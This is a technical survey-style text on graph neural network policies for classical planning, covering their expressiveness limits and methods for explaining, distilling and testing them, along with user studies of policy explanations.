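Most of the evidence for object graphs comes from classical planning, which deals with MDPs where every action has exactly one outcome and the aim is to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. A state is a set of facts, called atoms, such as down(5) or next(4, 5), where "next" means that one machine is directly above the other. A domain, such as Blocksworld, fixes the predicates and the types of action, while each instance has its own objects, starting state and goal.

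Edges in an ordinary graph connect two nodes, but an atom can mention one object, or three. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, therefore send messages through atoms. Each predicate p has its own small network, MLP_p (a multilayer perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network). For an atom q = p(o₁, …, oₘ), this network takes the vectors of all m objects and produces one message for each of them:

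m(q, o₁), …, m(q, oₘ) = MLP_p(h(o₁), …, h(oₘ))

Every object then combines the messages from all the atoms that mention it:

h′(o) = MLP_U(h(o), agg { m(q, o) })

After the last round, the readout adds up the objects and computes a single value for the state:

V(s) = MLP₂(Σ MLP₁(h(o)))

In the chain, the atom next(4, 5) sends one message to machine 4 and a different one to machine 5, so the network can learn which is higher. The atom down(5) sends a message only to machine 5. Extra atoms with their own predicates represent the goal. For example, "on" describes where a block is, and "on in the goal" describes where it should be.

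V(s) estimates how many steps remain to the goal, and the policy moves to the successor state with the lowest estimate. The number of small networks depends on the predicates, so the same weights work for any number of objects. By contrast, decision trees learned on small instances have no tests for components added later. A domain with new predicates still requires a new network.

### Training on optimal values

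Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner first trained the network on small instances that an optimal planner could solve. For each training state, they minimized |V(s) − V*(s)|, where V*(s) is the smallest number of steps to the goal. The network used 30 rounds of message passing and vectors of 32 numbers.

Ståhlberg and colleagues tested their policies on 306 larger instances from eleven families of tasks. In one family, a robot has to reach a place on a map. The training instances contained 27 to 102 objects and the test instances 171 to 326. With a smooth version of the maximum as agg, the policies solved all 306 instances, 300 of them in the fewest possible steps. With a sum, they solved 270, and 242 of those in the fewest possible steps. The researchers note that earlier work also found the maximum better suited to shortest paths.

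These results are strong because the policies neither searched ahead nor avoided states they had already visited. But each goal was simplified to a single fact, such as one particular block being clear, and the optimal plans averaged fewer than five steps. The simplification allowed exact targets to follow a general formula, whereas finding the shortest plan for an ordinary Blocksworld problem is NP-hard.

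### Training without exact targets

For problems with full goals, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, no longer required the values to be optimal. With one unit of cost per step, the Bellman equation is

V(s) = 1 + min V(s′)

where the minimum is over the possible successors s′. The new loss penalizes only values that are too low compared with those of the successors:

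max(0, 1 + min V(s′) − V(s))

If this loss is zero in every state, moving to the best successor always lowers V by at least 1, so the policy cannot loop. The loss can be zero even when the Bellman equation doesn't hold. For example, if V is twice the true distance to the goal, a state three steps away has a value of 6 and its best successor has a value of 4.

The full loss also keeps V between V* and 2V*, so a policy with zero loss takes at most twice as many steps as necessary. Computing these bounds requires the shortest distances for the training states. "Without supervision" therefore means only that the network doesn't have to reproduce those distances.

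The next table compares the inequality with the full Bellman equation. Sizes are numbers of objects, and the last two columns give the number of test instances solved.

| Domain | Training sizes | Test sizes | Inequality | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 4–7 | 9–17 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Delivery on a grid | 12–20 | 29–85 | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Gripper (carrying balls between rooms) | 8–12 | 16–46 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
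| Logistics | 5–18 | 15–37 | 17 of 28 | 1 of 28 |
| Miconic (controlling a lift) | 3–18 | 21–90 | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Reward (collecting rewards on a grid) | 9–100 | 225–625 | 11 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Spanner (collecting tools along a path) | 6–33 | 22–320 | 30 of 41 | 24 of 41 |
| Visitall (visiting cells of a grid) | 4–16 | 25–121 | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

The plans were usually close to optimal. On the 35 Miconic instances where an optimal planner finished in time, the policy took 1,170 steps in total, and the optimal total was 1,164. The exception was Logistics, where plans were almost ten times as long as optimal.

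Ståhlberg and colleagues attribute the failure of the Bellman equation on Blocksworld to the difficulty of optimal planning. If shortest distances are hard to compute, a network is unlikely to learn a function that gives them at every size. But this can't be the whole explanation. In *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2024) later trained the relational network directly on optimal distances for instances with up to 9 blocks, and it solved all 22 test instances with several towers and up to 20 blocks. Its values could be inexact and still rank the successors well enough. The method of enforcing the Bellman equation may therefore have caused part of the failure.

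The results in the table also depend on a rule that forbids the policy from revisiting a state. Without it, the number of instances solved with the inequality drops from 243 to 209, and no Logistics instances are solved. The rule makes the choice of action depend on previously visited states as well as the current one. It is also unsuitable for many probabilistic problems, where an action can lead back to an earlier state by chance.

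*Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) uses the same object vectors to define a policy instead of state values, and reinforcement learning can then adjust that policy directly.

### Scoring actions instead of states

A policy based on state values has to generate every successor state and run the network on each. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) instead trains the relational network to estimate Q(s, a) for each action from the current state alone. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) also learns Q-values this way and uses them to guide a search.

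To give the network something to score, these methods add an object for every available action and an atom that connects it to the objects it affects. In the chain, the action of rebooting machine 5 would become an object a₅ with the atom reboot(a₅, machine 5). After the message rounds, a final network computes the action's score from its own vector and the sum of the vectors of the ordinary objects:

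Q(s, a) = MLP(h(a), Σ h(o))

*Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (Müller, Oster and colleagues, 2026) found that choosing actions by Q-values was 4 to 18 times faster on average, depending on the type of network. But policies performed badly when the Q-values were trained on optimal plans in the usual way. Such plans contain only the actions the teacher took, so the network learned to predict the correct cost for those and often gave the same cost to every other action.

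They fixed this with an additional penalty for each action a that the teacher didn't take:

max(0, V*(s) + 1 − Q(s, a))

The penalty pushes the estimated cost of these actions at least one step above the optimal cost. This overestimates the cost of actions that are as good as the teacher's, but the teacher's action still has the lowest estimated cost. A second version uses a planning heuristic to set higher minimum costs for some actions.

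Müller and colleagues tested the policies on larger and larger instances, up to 100 objects in most domains, and stopped when the share of solved instances fell below 30%. The table shows the largest size each policy reached with the relational network.

| Domain | Training sizes | State values | Q-values | Q-values with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 2–16 | 52 | 5 | 54 |
| Logistics | 6–40 | 47 | 50 | 100 |
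| Rovers (planetary missions) | 10–26 | 53 | 36 | 100 |
| Floortile (painting tiles) | 7–18 | 8 | 8 | 60 |

The test limited the number of actions, not the running time, so speed doesn't explain these gains. The penalty provides information about bad actions that the state-value network never received, so the comparison doesn't show that Q-values themselves generalize better.

With one minute per instance, the versions of the Q-value policy with a penalty solved 58% to 60% of harder competition problems from seven domains. State-value policies solved 27%, and LAMA-first, an established planner that searches each instance from scratch, solved 55%, but LAMA-first was clearly ahead on Rovers and Satellite. Müller and colleagues tested only deterministic problems.

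### Probabilistic problems

Two earlier architectures, ASNets and SymNet, address probabilistic problems directly, and Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner cite both as inspiration for their 2021 network. ASNets, by Toyer and colleagues, alternates between layers for actions and layers for facts. It passes information between each action and the facts that the action requires or changes, and it uses the same weights for all actions of the same type. A network trained on a few small instances can therefore choose actions in larger ones.

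SymNet, by Garg, Bajpai and Mausam, builds a graph from the objects in a probabilistic problem and learns by reinforcement learning. It computes a vector for each node, then scores the actions with one shared network per action type. Its successor, SymNet 3.0, is designed to capture influences between distant objects. Ståhlberg and colleagues consider the earlier neural architectures more complex than their own and the results often less clear. However, their own tests were easier in one respect because the problems contained no randomness.

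High success rates in deterministic planning do not guarantee good results on the full SysAdmin problem, where random failures mean that one reboot can have many successor states. A policy based on state values has to average over these successors, which requires the transition probabilities, while a Q-value already includes this average. SysAdmin also has no final goal, so the relevant measure is the reward collected over time, not the share of instances solved. Ståhlberg and colleagues suggest training their network on optimal expected costs for stochastic MDPs but did not test this.

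### What two variables can't express

A standard GNN cannot learn some policies, however long it trains. Its limits correspond to a logic called C2. This is first-order logic with only two variables, which can be reused within a formula, plus counting phrases such as "there are at least three y". The first-order rule for the chain fits into C2 because its only variables are x and y.

Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that a standard GNN can compute a logical property of nodes exactly when the property can be expressed in the part of C2 where each new variable must be a neighbour of the previous one. If every round also includes a summary of the whole graph, the network can compute every node property that C2 can express. When two states satisfy exactly the same C2 formulas, message passing from identical starting vectors gives them the same value.

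This causes problems in Logistics, where trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. Leaving the vehicles aside, suppose two cities each have two locations, with a package at one of them. In one state, each package has to go to the other location in its own city. In another, the destinations are swapped, so both packages have to fly. The second state needs a longer plan, but a standard network gives both states the same value. In both, every package has one current location and one destination, and every city has one location with a package and one that is a destination. Each object therefore receives the same messages in both states, however many rounds there are.

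To tell the states apart, the network would have to connect a package, a location and a city, which takes three variables. The 2021 and 2022 networks fill half of each starting vector with random numbers to break such symmetries, but this didn't make Logistics easy. Policies made of readable rules can have the same limit. In *Learning General Policies From Examples*, Bonet and Geffner (2025) consider neural policies opaque and their own rules understandable, but they point out that the limit also affects rules whose features are written in description logic, a common language for such features.

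Whether a problem fits into C2 can also depend on how it is described. If each cell of a maze is an object, a standard network can learn to navigate around obstacles. If the objects are instead the rows and columns, a cell is a pair of objects, and moving to a neighbouring cell involves a third. On small mazes described this way, the relational network solved only 60% of the test instances, though these were hardly larger than the training instances. It could learn distances that ignore the obstacles, but not the true distances.

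### Adding pairs of objects

One solution is to compute a vector for every set of three objects, but this takes n³ vectors and about n⁴ messages for n objects. With 50 objects, there would be 125,000 vectors. Ståhlberg and colleagues propose a cheaper network, R-GNN[t], which computes vectors for pairs and so needs only 2,500. It leaves the relational network unchanged and rewrites its input:

1. Every ordered pair of objects becomes an object in its own right.
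2. Every atom now mentions all the pairs that its objects can form.
3. New "triangle" atoms connect the pairs (a, b), (b, c) and (a, c), provided that a is related to b and b to c.

The number t determines which objects count as related. With t = 0, the network adds no triangles. With t = 1, two objects are related if they appear together in an atom, and with t = 2, they are also related if a third object connects them. In Logistics, a triangle can combine "package A is at location 3" with "location 3 is in city 1" and send the result to the pair (package A, city 1). If the same pair also receives a message about the package's destination, the network can detect that the package doesn't have to fly.

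The table shows the share of test instances that each network solved. The last column is for a network that adds every possible triangle.

| Domain | Training | Test | Standard | t = 0 | t = 1 | All triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 2–5 cities | 15–19 cities | 50% | 45% | 100% | 75% |
| Visitall with rows and columns | up to 21 cells | up to 100 cells | 25% | 75% | 100% | 95% |
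| Grid (keys and locked doors) | small layouts | different, usually larger layouts | 45% | 60% | 75% | 50% |
| Gripper | up to 14 balls | 16–50 balls | 100% | 100% | 61% | 100% |

A network that adds every triangle is, in theory, at least as expressive as one with t = 1, but it did worse on the three domains that need more than C2. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026) similarly notes that Edge Transformers, which have the expressive power of three-variable logic, often do worse than networks that need less computation.

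Gripper doesn't need the triangles, and Ståhlberg and colleagues think the extra messages with t = 1 slowed training there. But the network with all triangles exchanges even more messages and solved every Gripper instance, so this explanation is incomplete.

The amount of computation also depends on the predicates. In the chain of fourteen machines, t = 1 adds 116 triangles if atoms connect only neighbouring machines. If the input also includes above(y, x), every machine is related to every other, and the number rises to 14³ = 2,744. With a hundred machines, the two numbers would be 890 and a million.

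A standard network can sometimes reach the goal in a domain that needs more than C2. In a domain where vacuum robots can each use different routes, it solved all 20 test instances, but its plans averaged 215 steps, compared with 9 for R-GNN[0] and R-GNN[1]. Müller and colleagues found that Q-value policies with the standard relational network solved more than 80% of Logistics instances on average across sizes up to 100 objects. They used other instances and a different training method, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show that the C2 limit alone doesn't predict how many instances a policy will solve.

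### How far messages travel

Even a property that C2 can express may need more rounds than the network has. Information crosses one link per round, just as the 1 from machine 5 moved down the chain. Each round corresponds to another level of nesting in the logical formula, as in "some y is next to x, and some x is next to that y". A network with 30 rounds can detect whether two objects are connected by a path of up to 60 links, because messages from both ends can meet in the middle, but it can't measure shortest paths longer than 30. Ståhlberg and colleagues warn that such a network may fail to clear a block if the tower above it is much taller than 30 blocks.

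More rounds make training slower and use more memory. The alternative is to add atoms that act as shortcuts. In the Spanner domain, locations form a line, and Ståhlberg and colleagues added an atom for every pair of locations where one is reachable from the other. The distance to the exit is then the number of locations further along the line, which the network can count in one round. On 36 smaller test instances, a network with 10 rounds and no shortcuts solved 12. With shortcuts, a network with 5 rounds solved 31 and one with 2 rounds solved all 36, probably because the smaller network overfitted less.

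According to Ståhlberg and colleagues, a line of 100 locations needs about 10,000 such atoms, which makes training and testing much slower. In the machine chain, the predicate "above" is the same kind of shortcut. It reduces the number of rounds from thirteen to one, but someone has to add it to the problem description before training starts.

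## What can be read from a graph neural network

A person can read the input and output of a GNN policy directly. The input names objects and relations, as in down(5) or next(4, 5), and the output is a score for each action or an estimated value V(s) for each state. If V(s) estimates the number of steps left, it should fall by about 1 at every step, so a rise during a run shows where something went wrong. If the network scores rebooting machine 5 at 135 and machine 10 at 130, the operator can see which action scores higher and how much choosing the other would lose.

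Everything in between consists of vectors whose entries have no stated meaning. The hand-built network for the machine chain is an exception, because its two entries mean "this machine is down" and "some machine above it is down". In a trained network, each object might have 32 entries, which training sets to whatever lowers the loss, so the network fails Lipton's decomposability criterion. It isn't simulatable either. With 32 entries per machine, the small network that computes messages between two machines might have two layers of 64 × 64 weights, so thirteen links over thirteen rounds would take about 1.4 million multiplications for one state of the chain.

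### Selecting the links that matter

The most common way to get more out of a GNN is to ask which nodes and links a particular output depends on. GNNExplainer, a method from 2019, looks for a small subgraph G_S and a few node features X_S that reveal as much as possible about the network's prediction Y. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives its objective as

max I(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S, X = X_S)

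Here I is the mutual information and H is the entropy, the same measure that tree learners use. H(Y) doesn't depend on the selection, so the method in effect minimizes the last term, which is the uncertainty left when the network receives only the selected part. There are too many subgraphs to try them all, so GNNExplainer gives every link and feature a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts these weights gradually.

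Another explainer, CF-GNNExplainer, looks for the smallest set of links whose removal changes the prediction. Input×Gradient, an explainer for neural networks in general, multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input.

Suppose machines 5 and 10 in the chain are down, and the operator wants to know why the hand-built network doesn't mark machine 10 for rebooting. Cutting any of the five links between the two machines would stop the message from machine 5, and the network would then mark machine 10. A selection that highlights these five links therefore explains the decision well.

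Removing links reveals almost nothing about why the policy chose machine 5. Machines 1 to 4 are up and send only zeros, so cutting the links above machine 5 makes no difference. The explanation then consists of machine 5 alone and omits part of the reason, which is that no machine further up has failed. A reader might wrongly conclude that the policy reboots any machine that is down.

### Whether the selections are faithful

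*B-cos GNNs* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the computation the model actually performed. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) measures faithfulness by sufficiency, which is high if the prediction stays the same when everything outside the explanation changes, and necessity, which is high if the prediction changes when the explanation changes. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. The paper proves that for some tasks, trivially small explanations score zero.

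Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on which changes the test allows. "Machine 5 is down" is a sufficient explanation for rebooting machine 5 if the test can only delete links. If the test can also switch machine 1 from up to down, the explanation is no longer sufficient, because the network would then choose machine 1.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) compared eight explainers on ten tasks and generated about two million explanations. To test an explainer's ranking of links, they removed the links one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and compared the effect on the network's output with that of removing them in random order. The score is the share of steps at which the explainer's order had reduced the output more than the random order had. A random ranking should score about 0.5.

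| Explainer | Classifying nodes | Predicting node values | Classifying links | Predicting link values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GNNExplainer's rankings of links were thus hardly better than random, but its rankings of node features scored from 0.60 to 0.90. Nerini and colleagues warn that a score below 0.5 doesn't prove a ranking is worse than random, because their measure counts ties as failures. But ties can't fully explain GNNExplainer's low scores, since Integrated Gradients scored between 0.84 and 1.00 on the same predictions. Nerini and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradient methods' direct access to the network's weights.

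Even a faithful ranking can be too long to read. In node classification, Integrated Gradients gave the shortest explanations, but an average of 37 links still had to be removed before the predicted class changed, compared with 43 for GNNExplainer. GNNExplainer also gives slightly different results each time, so users have to run it more than once.

These results come from two-layer networks and tasks such as classifying the nodes of a citation network, so they may not carry over to policies. A planning network can have 30 rounds of message passing, and deleting an atom from its input can create a state that never occurs. Without next(4, 5), for example, the chain splits in two. If the network was trained only on whole chains, its output for the broken chain may be poor evidence of how it handles real states. A test for policies should also measure whether the chosen action changes, since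 a score can fall a lot without changing the action.

An explanation must do more than look plausible. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) cites work on images in which some explainers roughly outlined the objects, so judging them by eye could be misleading. It also cites a study that found GNN explanations fragile under adversarial attacks, which are deliberately chosen changes to the input.

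### Attention weights

Graph attention networks seem to offer an explanation at no extra cost. Each node computes a weight α(v, w) for every neighbour and adds up the weighted messages:

m(v) = Σ α(v, w) M(h(w)), where the weights for each node v add up to 1

A neighbour's effect depends on both its weight and its message, so a large weight alone doesn't show that the neighbour mattered. A neighbour with a weight of 0.9 and a message of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a message of 5 contributes 0.5. In the chain, each machine receives messages only from the machine directly above it, so that weight is always 1, whatever the state. After several rounds of message passing, a neighbour's message also contains information from nodes further away, and the weight can't be used to separate that information from the neighbour's own.

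Attention weights therefore need to be tested like any other ranking. One could remove links in order of their weight and check whether the output changes faster than when links are removed in random order. Nerini and colleagues explained attention networks, among other models, but did not score the attention weights as explanations.

### Testing for a feature someone has in mind

Explainers deal with one decision at a time. To find out what a network computes in general, one can guess a feature and check whether the vectors contain it. In Blocksworld, for example, suppose the goal is to clear one block that has n others above it. If n is at least 1 and the robot's hand is empty, the shortest plan takes

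V*(s) = 2n − 1

steps. The robot picks up and puts down each block above the target, except that the plan ends as soon as it lifts the last one. If the robot is already holding a block, the plan takes one step more. A network that predicts these values might be counting the blocks above the target.

Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner tested their 2021 networks for handwritten features of this kind. They fitted a linear regression to predict the features from the values the network computes after summing over all the objects. If the regression's error is close to zero, the network has probably learned equivalent features. Hoenzelaer's master's thesis at RWTH Aachen University, *Logical Distillation of General Policies From GNNs* (2026), reports that this worked for some problems, while for others the learned features remain unknown.

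The method can only find features that someone has thought of. A good fit shows only that the information is present, not that the network's output depends on it.

### Turning the network into formulas

Logical distillation doesn't need a guess. Pluska, Welke and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks*, fit a stack of small decision trees to a trained GNN and read logical formulas from them. They call the result an iterated decision tree. The method processes the network's layers in order and does the following for each:

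1. For every node, list which features it has and count how many of its neighbours have each feature.
2. Fit a small tree that predicts the node's vector in this layer from these features and counts.
3. Turn each leaf into a formula by joining the tests on its path with "and".
4. Merge leaves with similar predicted vectors step by step, and join the formulas in each group with "or".
5. Add the new formulas to the list of features for the next layer.

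Each layer can add one level of nesting to the formulas, as a round of message passing does. If some nodes are blue, for example, the first layer might produce the formula "has a blue neighbour", and the second might use it to produce "has a neighbour that has no blue neighbours". A final tree then predicts the label of the whole graph from the number of nodes that satisfy each formula.

The network's vectors only guide the search and don't appear in the formulas. The idea is that nodes with similar vectors probably play similar roles, so a split that separates nodes with different vectors is likely to be useful. Merging leaves by similarity also limits the number of formulas. A tree with four leaves produces seven formulas, although its leaves could form 15 different groups.

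Pluska and colleagues tested the method on graph classification. They report that the distilled models are succinct and about as accurate as the original networks, and more accurate when the true rule can be expressed in C2, the two-variable logic that corresponds to GNNs. According to Hoenzelaer, they limited the trees to a depth of two to keep the formulas readable.

Flattening the layers into one ordinary tree isn't always practical. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) proves that applying a simple tree repeatedly to a graph can produce a function that no ordinary tree of polynomial size can represent. Its distillation algorithm is efficient only if the graphs have a fixed size, the trees are shallow and the number of rounds is constant. The method of Pluska and colleagues is a heuristic that isn't guaranteed to find the right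 formulas. For some networks those formulas may not exist, because *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* (2025) shows that GNNs that also use a summary of the whole graph can express properties that C2 cannot.

### Distilling a planning network

Hoenzelaer extended the method to the relational networks that Ståhlberg and colleagues use for planning. The trees can now count neighbours separately for each relation and direction, so they can distinguish the blocks above a block from those below it.

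The output also had to change, because the network predicts the number of steps to the goal and a tree can't predict a value larger than any it saw in training. The extended method instead turns the formulas into features of the whole state, such as whether some object satisfies a formula or how many objects do, and also learns combinations of these features. A linear regression then predicts the value as a weighted sum of the features, and the policy uses these values as it would the network's.

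The thesis covers five problems, each with a single fact as its goal. In Gripper, a robot must take one ball to a certain room. In Miconic, a lift must bring one passenger to the right floor. The two Blocksworld problems are to clear a given block and to put one given block on another. In Visitall, a robot must reach one cell of a grid. The table shows some of the best distilled models that Hoenzelaer presents and the networks they were distilled from. The errors are average differences from the true number of steps.

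| Problem | Objects in training | Objects in test | Network's test error | Distilled model's test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 8–16 | 22–46 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Miconic | 3–24 | 36–90 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Clear a block | 2–9 | 12–17 | 0.017 | 0.131 |
| Put one block on another | 2–9 | 12–17 | 0.020 | 0.231 |
| Visitall | 25–49 | 81–100 | 0.039 | 0.576 |

All five distilled models fit the training data perfectly. In Gripper and Miconic, they also made no errors on the larger test instances, outperforming the networks that guided them. However, the optimal plan never takes more than five steps in Gripper or four in Miconic, no matter how many objects there are. The models only had to ignore the extra balls and passengers, which are irrelevant.

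In the other three problems, larger instances can need longer plans. The Blocksworld models predicted high values fairly well but made mistakes on low ones. The Visitall models failed on distances longer than those in training. The original network also underestimated such distances, so distillation wasn't the only cause.

The results also depended heavily on chance. Two Gripper models had the same settings except for the random seed, but one was perfect and the other was off by 1.3 steps on average. In Miconic, Hoenzelaer obtained perfect models from one network but none from another whose own error was lower.

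A low average error doesn't guarantee a good policy either. One distilled Miconic model had a test error of 0.0053, slightly lower than the 0.0063 of the network in the table. But it sometimes failed to distinguish states three steps from the goal from those four steps away, so its policy might not be optimal. The network distinguished such states well enough to choose an optimal action in every tested state.

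### Why nobody could read the formulas

The perfect Miconic model looks simple at first:

V(s) = F₁ + F₂ + 3F₃ + 3F₄ + 3F₅ + 4F₆

Each F is 1 if its formula is true in the state and 0 otherwise. The perfect Gripper model is similar, with four weights of 1 and one of 3. But Hoenzelaer found all the formulas too complex to interpret.

The formulas are large because they are nested. Perfect Gripper models needed trees of depth four in each of five layers. If a formula joins four conditions, and each of these is a formula with four conditions from the layer below, five layers expand to 4⁵ = 1,024 conditions, not counting the alternatives that "or" adds. The trees of Pluska and colleagues were half as deep, and Hoenzelaer found no explanation for why planning needed deeper ones.

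Shorter formulas are enough for these problems. The thesis includes handwritten value functions for all five, and the one for Gripper uses six short features, such as "the robot is holding the right ball but is in the wrong room". The integer weights in the distilled model suggest that simpler equivalents exist, but nobody has found a way to derive them automatically. Without knowing what a formula means, a person can use a computer to find the policy's action but can't describe in words what the policy does.

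One model for clearing a block came closer to being readable. One of its eleven features counts objects and has a weight of 2. This weight matches the 2n in the handwritten formula, so the feature may count the blocks above the target. The count can't be exact on larger instances, however, or the model would make fewer errors there.

Part of the difficulty is that the input to the network and the trees only includes which block lies directly on which, not the relation "above". Taller towers therefore need more layers, just as a longer machine chain needs more rounds of message passing. Hoenzelaer suggests giving the trees relations such as "above" but does not test this.

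### Rules learned without a network

Bonet and Geffner learn general policies directly as rules over logical features. Their policy for clearing a block uses two features. H is true if the robot is holding a block, and n is the number of blocks above the target. The policy has two rules:

- If H is false and n > 0, make H true and reduce n.
- If H is true, make H false and leave n unchanged.

In words, the robot picks up a block that is above the target, then puts it down somewhere not above the target. The rules describe how the features should change instead of naming an action, so a person has to find an action with the right effect. This is easy here because the robot can only pick up the top block of a tower. The policy works for any number of blocks.

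A person can also prove from these rules that the policy can't run forever, because the first rule reduces n and no rule increases it. The proof holds whatever H and n mean. If the second rule allowed n to change in any way, the robot could keep putting the same block back. Bonet and Geffner build a condition of this kind into the learning algorithm, so every policy it returns is certain to stop. Only tests on sample states show how well the distilled models work. The proof assumes that actions have fixed effects. If machines in the chain could fail at random, the number of down machines could rise without any rule allowing it.

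The rules are short partly because the features are already available when learning starts. A program generates a large pool of candidate features by combining the problem's predicates according to a grammar, up to a chosen complexity. For Blocksworld, the pool includes "the blocks above the target". Finding these blocks requires following the relation "on" through any number of blocks. The grammar has an operator for this, but the GNN has to follow the relation one link at a time.

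Earlier symbolic methods could handle only a few hundred states and features, because a solver chose the features and the good moves together. Bonet and Geffner use a planner to generate examples of good moves, then select a simple set of features consistent with them. They report that this works with millions of states and hundreds of thousands of features. Unlike the earlier methods, theirs may fail to find a policy even when the feature pool contains suitable features. When it fails, they can find out why and sometimes fix the problem.

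The rules can only use features that the grammar can express. A GNN does not need a predefined pool of features, which is an advantage when nobody knows which features matter.

### When "explainable" is a fair word

When a GNN policy takes a graph with named objects as input, a person can read which facts the network receives, but not how it combines them. The graph input alone therefore doesn't make the policy explainable.

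A highlighted subgraph can explain a single decision if it passes a deletion test on that policy's own states. Even then, it may not help predict the next decision, so it isn't enough to call the whole policy explainable. An operator who sees the five highlighted links between machines 5 and 10 learns why machine 10 has to wait, but not what the network would do if machine 3 also failed.

Distilled formulas cover every state, so they could make the policy readable if they were short enough. It also matters whether they replace the network or only describe it, as with a tree fitted to a network. The perfect Gripper model could replace its network, but its formulas are no easier to understand than the network's vectors. If the network still chooses the actions, a test should measure how often the formulas would choose a different one, because the Miconic results show that the average error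 in the values is a poor guide to this.

The word "explainable" fits a GNN policy best when someone can state a short rule, such as one for counting the blocks above a target, and show that the network's choices follow it on instances larger than those in training. That person can then predict what the network will do in a new state before running it. Nobody has such a rule for most GNN policies, so "tested" describes them better.

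## Whether people can follow and check these policies

The most direct way to test whether a policy is readable is to show it to people and ask them what it will do next. This is an experimental test of what Lipton calls simulatability. People may also use a policy in other ways, such as working alongside it or correcting it, and doing well on one of these tasks doesn't guarantee doing well on another.

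### Predicting the next action

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, tested 231 people recruited online. A simulated car followed a handwritten decision tree of depth 3 to drive along a highway. Each participant received this policy in one of four formats: the tree itself, text generated from a template, that text edited into simpler language, or a program made of if-else statements. All four contained the same information, so the comparison isolates the effect of format.

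Participants watched four eight-second clips and, after each one, chose the car's next sequence of actions from five options. They then received the explanation and repeated the task. Each time they also stated their confidence c, from 0.2 to 1. The score compares their answers before and after the explanation:

score = Σ c_after δ_after − Σ c_before δ_before

Here δ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and each sum runs over the four questions. Someone who went from four wrong answers, each with confidence 0.2, to four correct answers, each with confidence 0.8, would score 3.2 − (−0.8) = 4.

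The tree helped people predict the car's actions better than either text did. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023), a preprint of the study, estimates that people answered 1.3 more of the four questions correctly with the tree than with the edited text, and 1.1 more than with the template text. But participants rated the edited text as more useful than the tree or the program, and the format had no significant effect on trust. People's ratings therefore don't reliably show how well they can predict a policy's actions.

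The edited text did relatively better among people with little computer science experience, and one participant called the program "functionally useless". No control group answered the questions again without an explanation, so the study is better evidence of which format helps most than of how much each one helps.

Other studies have used similar tests on Atari games. *ReShap* (2026) measures the accuracy, response time and trust of 50 people as they infer a decision tree's action in four Ms. Pac-Man states. Since the study includes only one model, it can't show whether a tree is easier to follow than another form of policy. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) adds a task in which people watch clips of an original policy and an interpretable one, then rate their trust in each. This tests how people judge the agents' play, which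 they can do without reading either policy.

### Working with a policy

Being able to predict a teammate's actions doesn't necessarily make a team faster. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in the building game Minecraft. The artificial teammate used two handwritten decision trees with four leaves each, one to infer what the human was doing and one to choose its own action.

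In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions: no explanation, a short phrase giving the trees' current outputs, and the trees themselves with the active path highlighted. The researchers interrupted the game every two minutes to ask questions. The explanations made no significant difference to how well people knew the current situation, but both kinds helped them understand how the teammate made decisions. Only the trees significantly improved people's predictions of its future behaviour compared with no explanation.

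In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built a house of 89 objects with the teammate as quickly as they could. The researchers divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices by how fast they had built the house alone. Novices were faster with the short phrase than with the trees or no explanation, and the trees gave them no significant benefit. Experts were slower with explanations than without. They also did worse when they saw both trees than when they saw only the one that chose the teammate's actions.

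Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts lost more time reading the explanations than they gained from understanding their teammate. Even so, participants rated the teammate as more intelligent when it displayed its trees. The split between experts and novices came from a preliminary analysis and left small groups, so another experiment needs to confirm the opposite effects.

An explanation may be more useful if people can read it between rounds and change the policy. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare and deliver soup. They assigned ten people to each of five conditions:

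| Artificial partner | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|
| Tree | The player saw the tree and could edit it |
| Tree | A program retrained the tree for five minutes, then the player saw the result |
| Tree | The player saw the tree, which stayed the same |
| Tree | The player didn't see the tree, which stayed the same |
| Neural network | The player didn't see the policy, which stayed the same |

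Each person played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one, a barrier forced the partners to pass items to each other. In the other, they could work separately, but soups with mixed ingredients earned more. The researchers trained the trees by reinforcement learning and pruned them to two leaves for one kitchen and three for the other.

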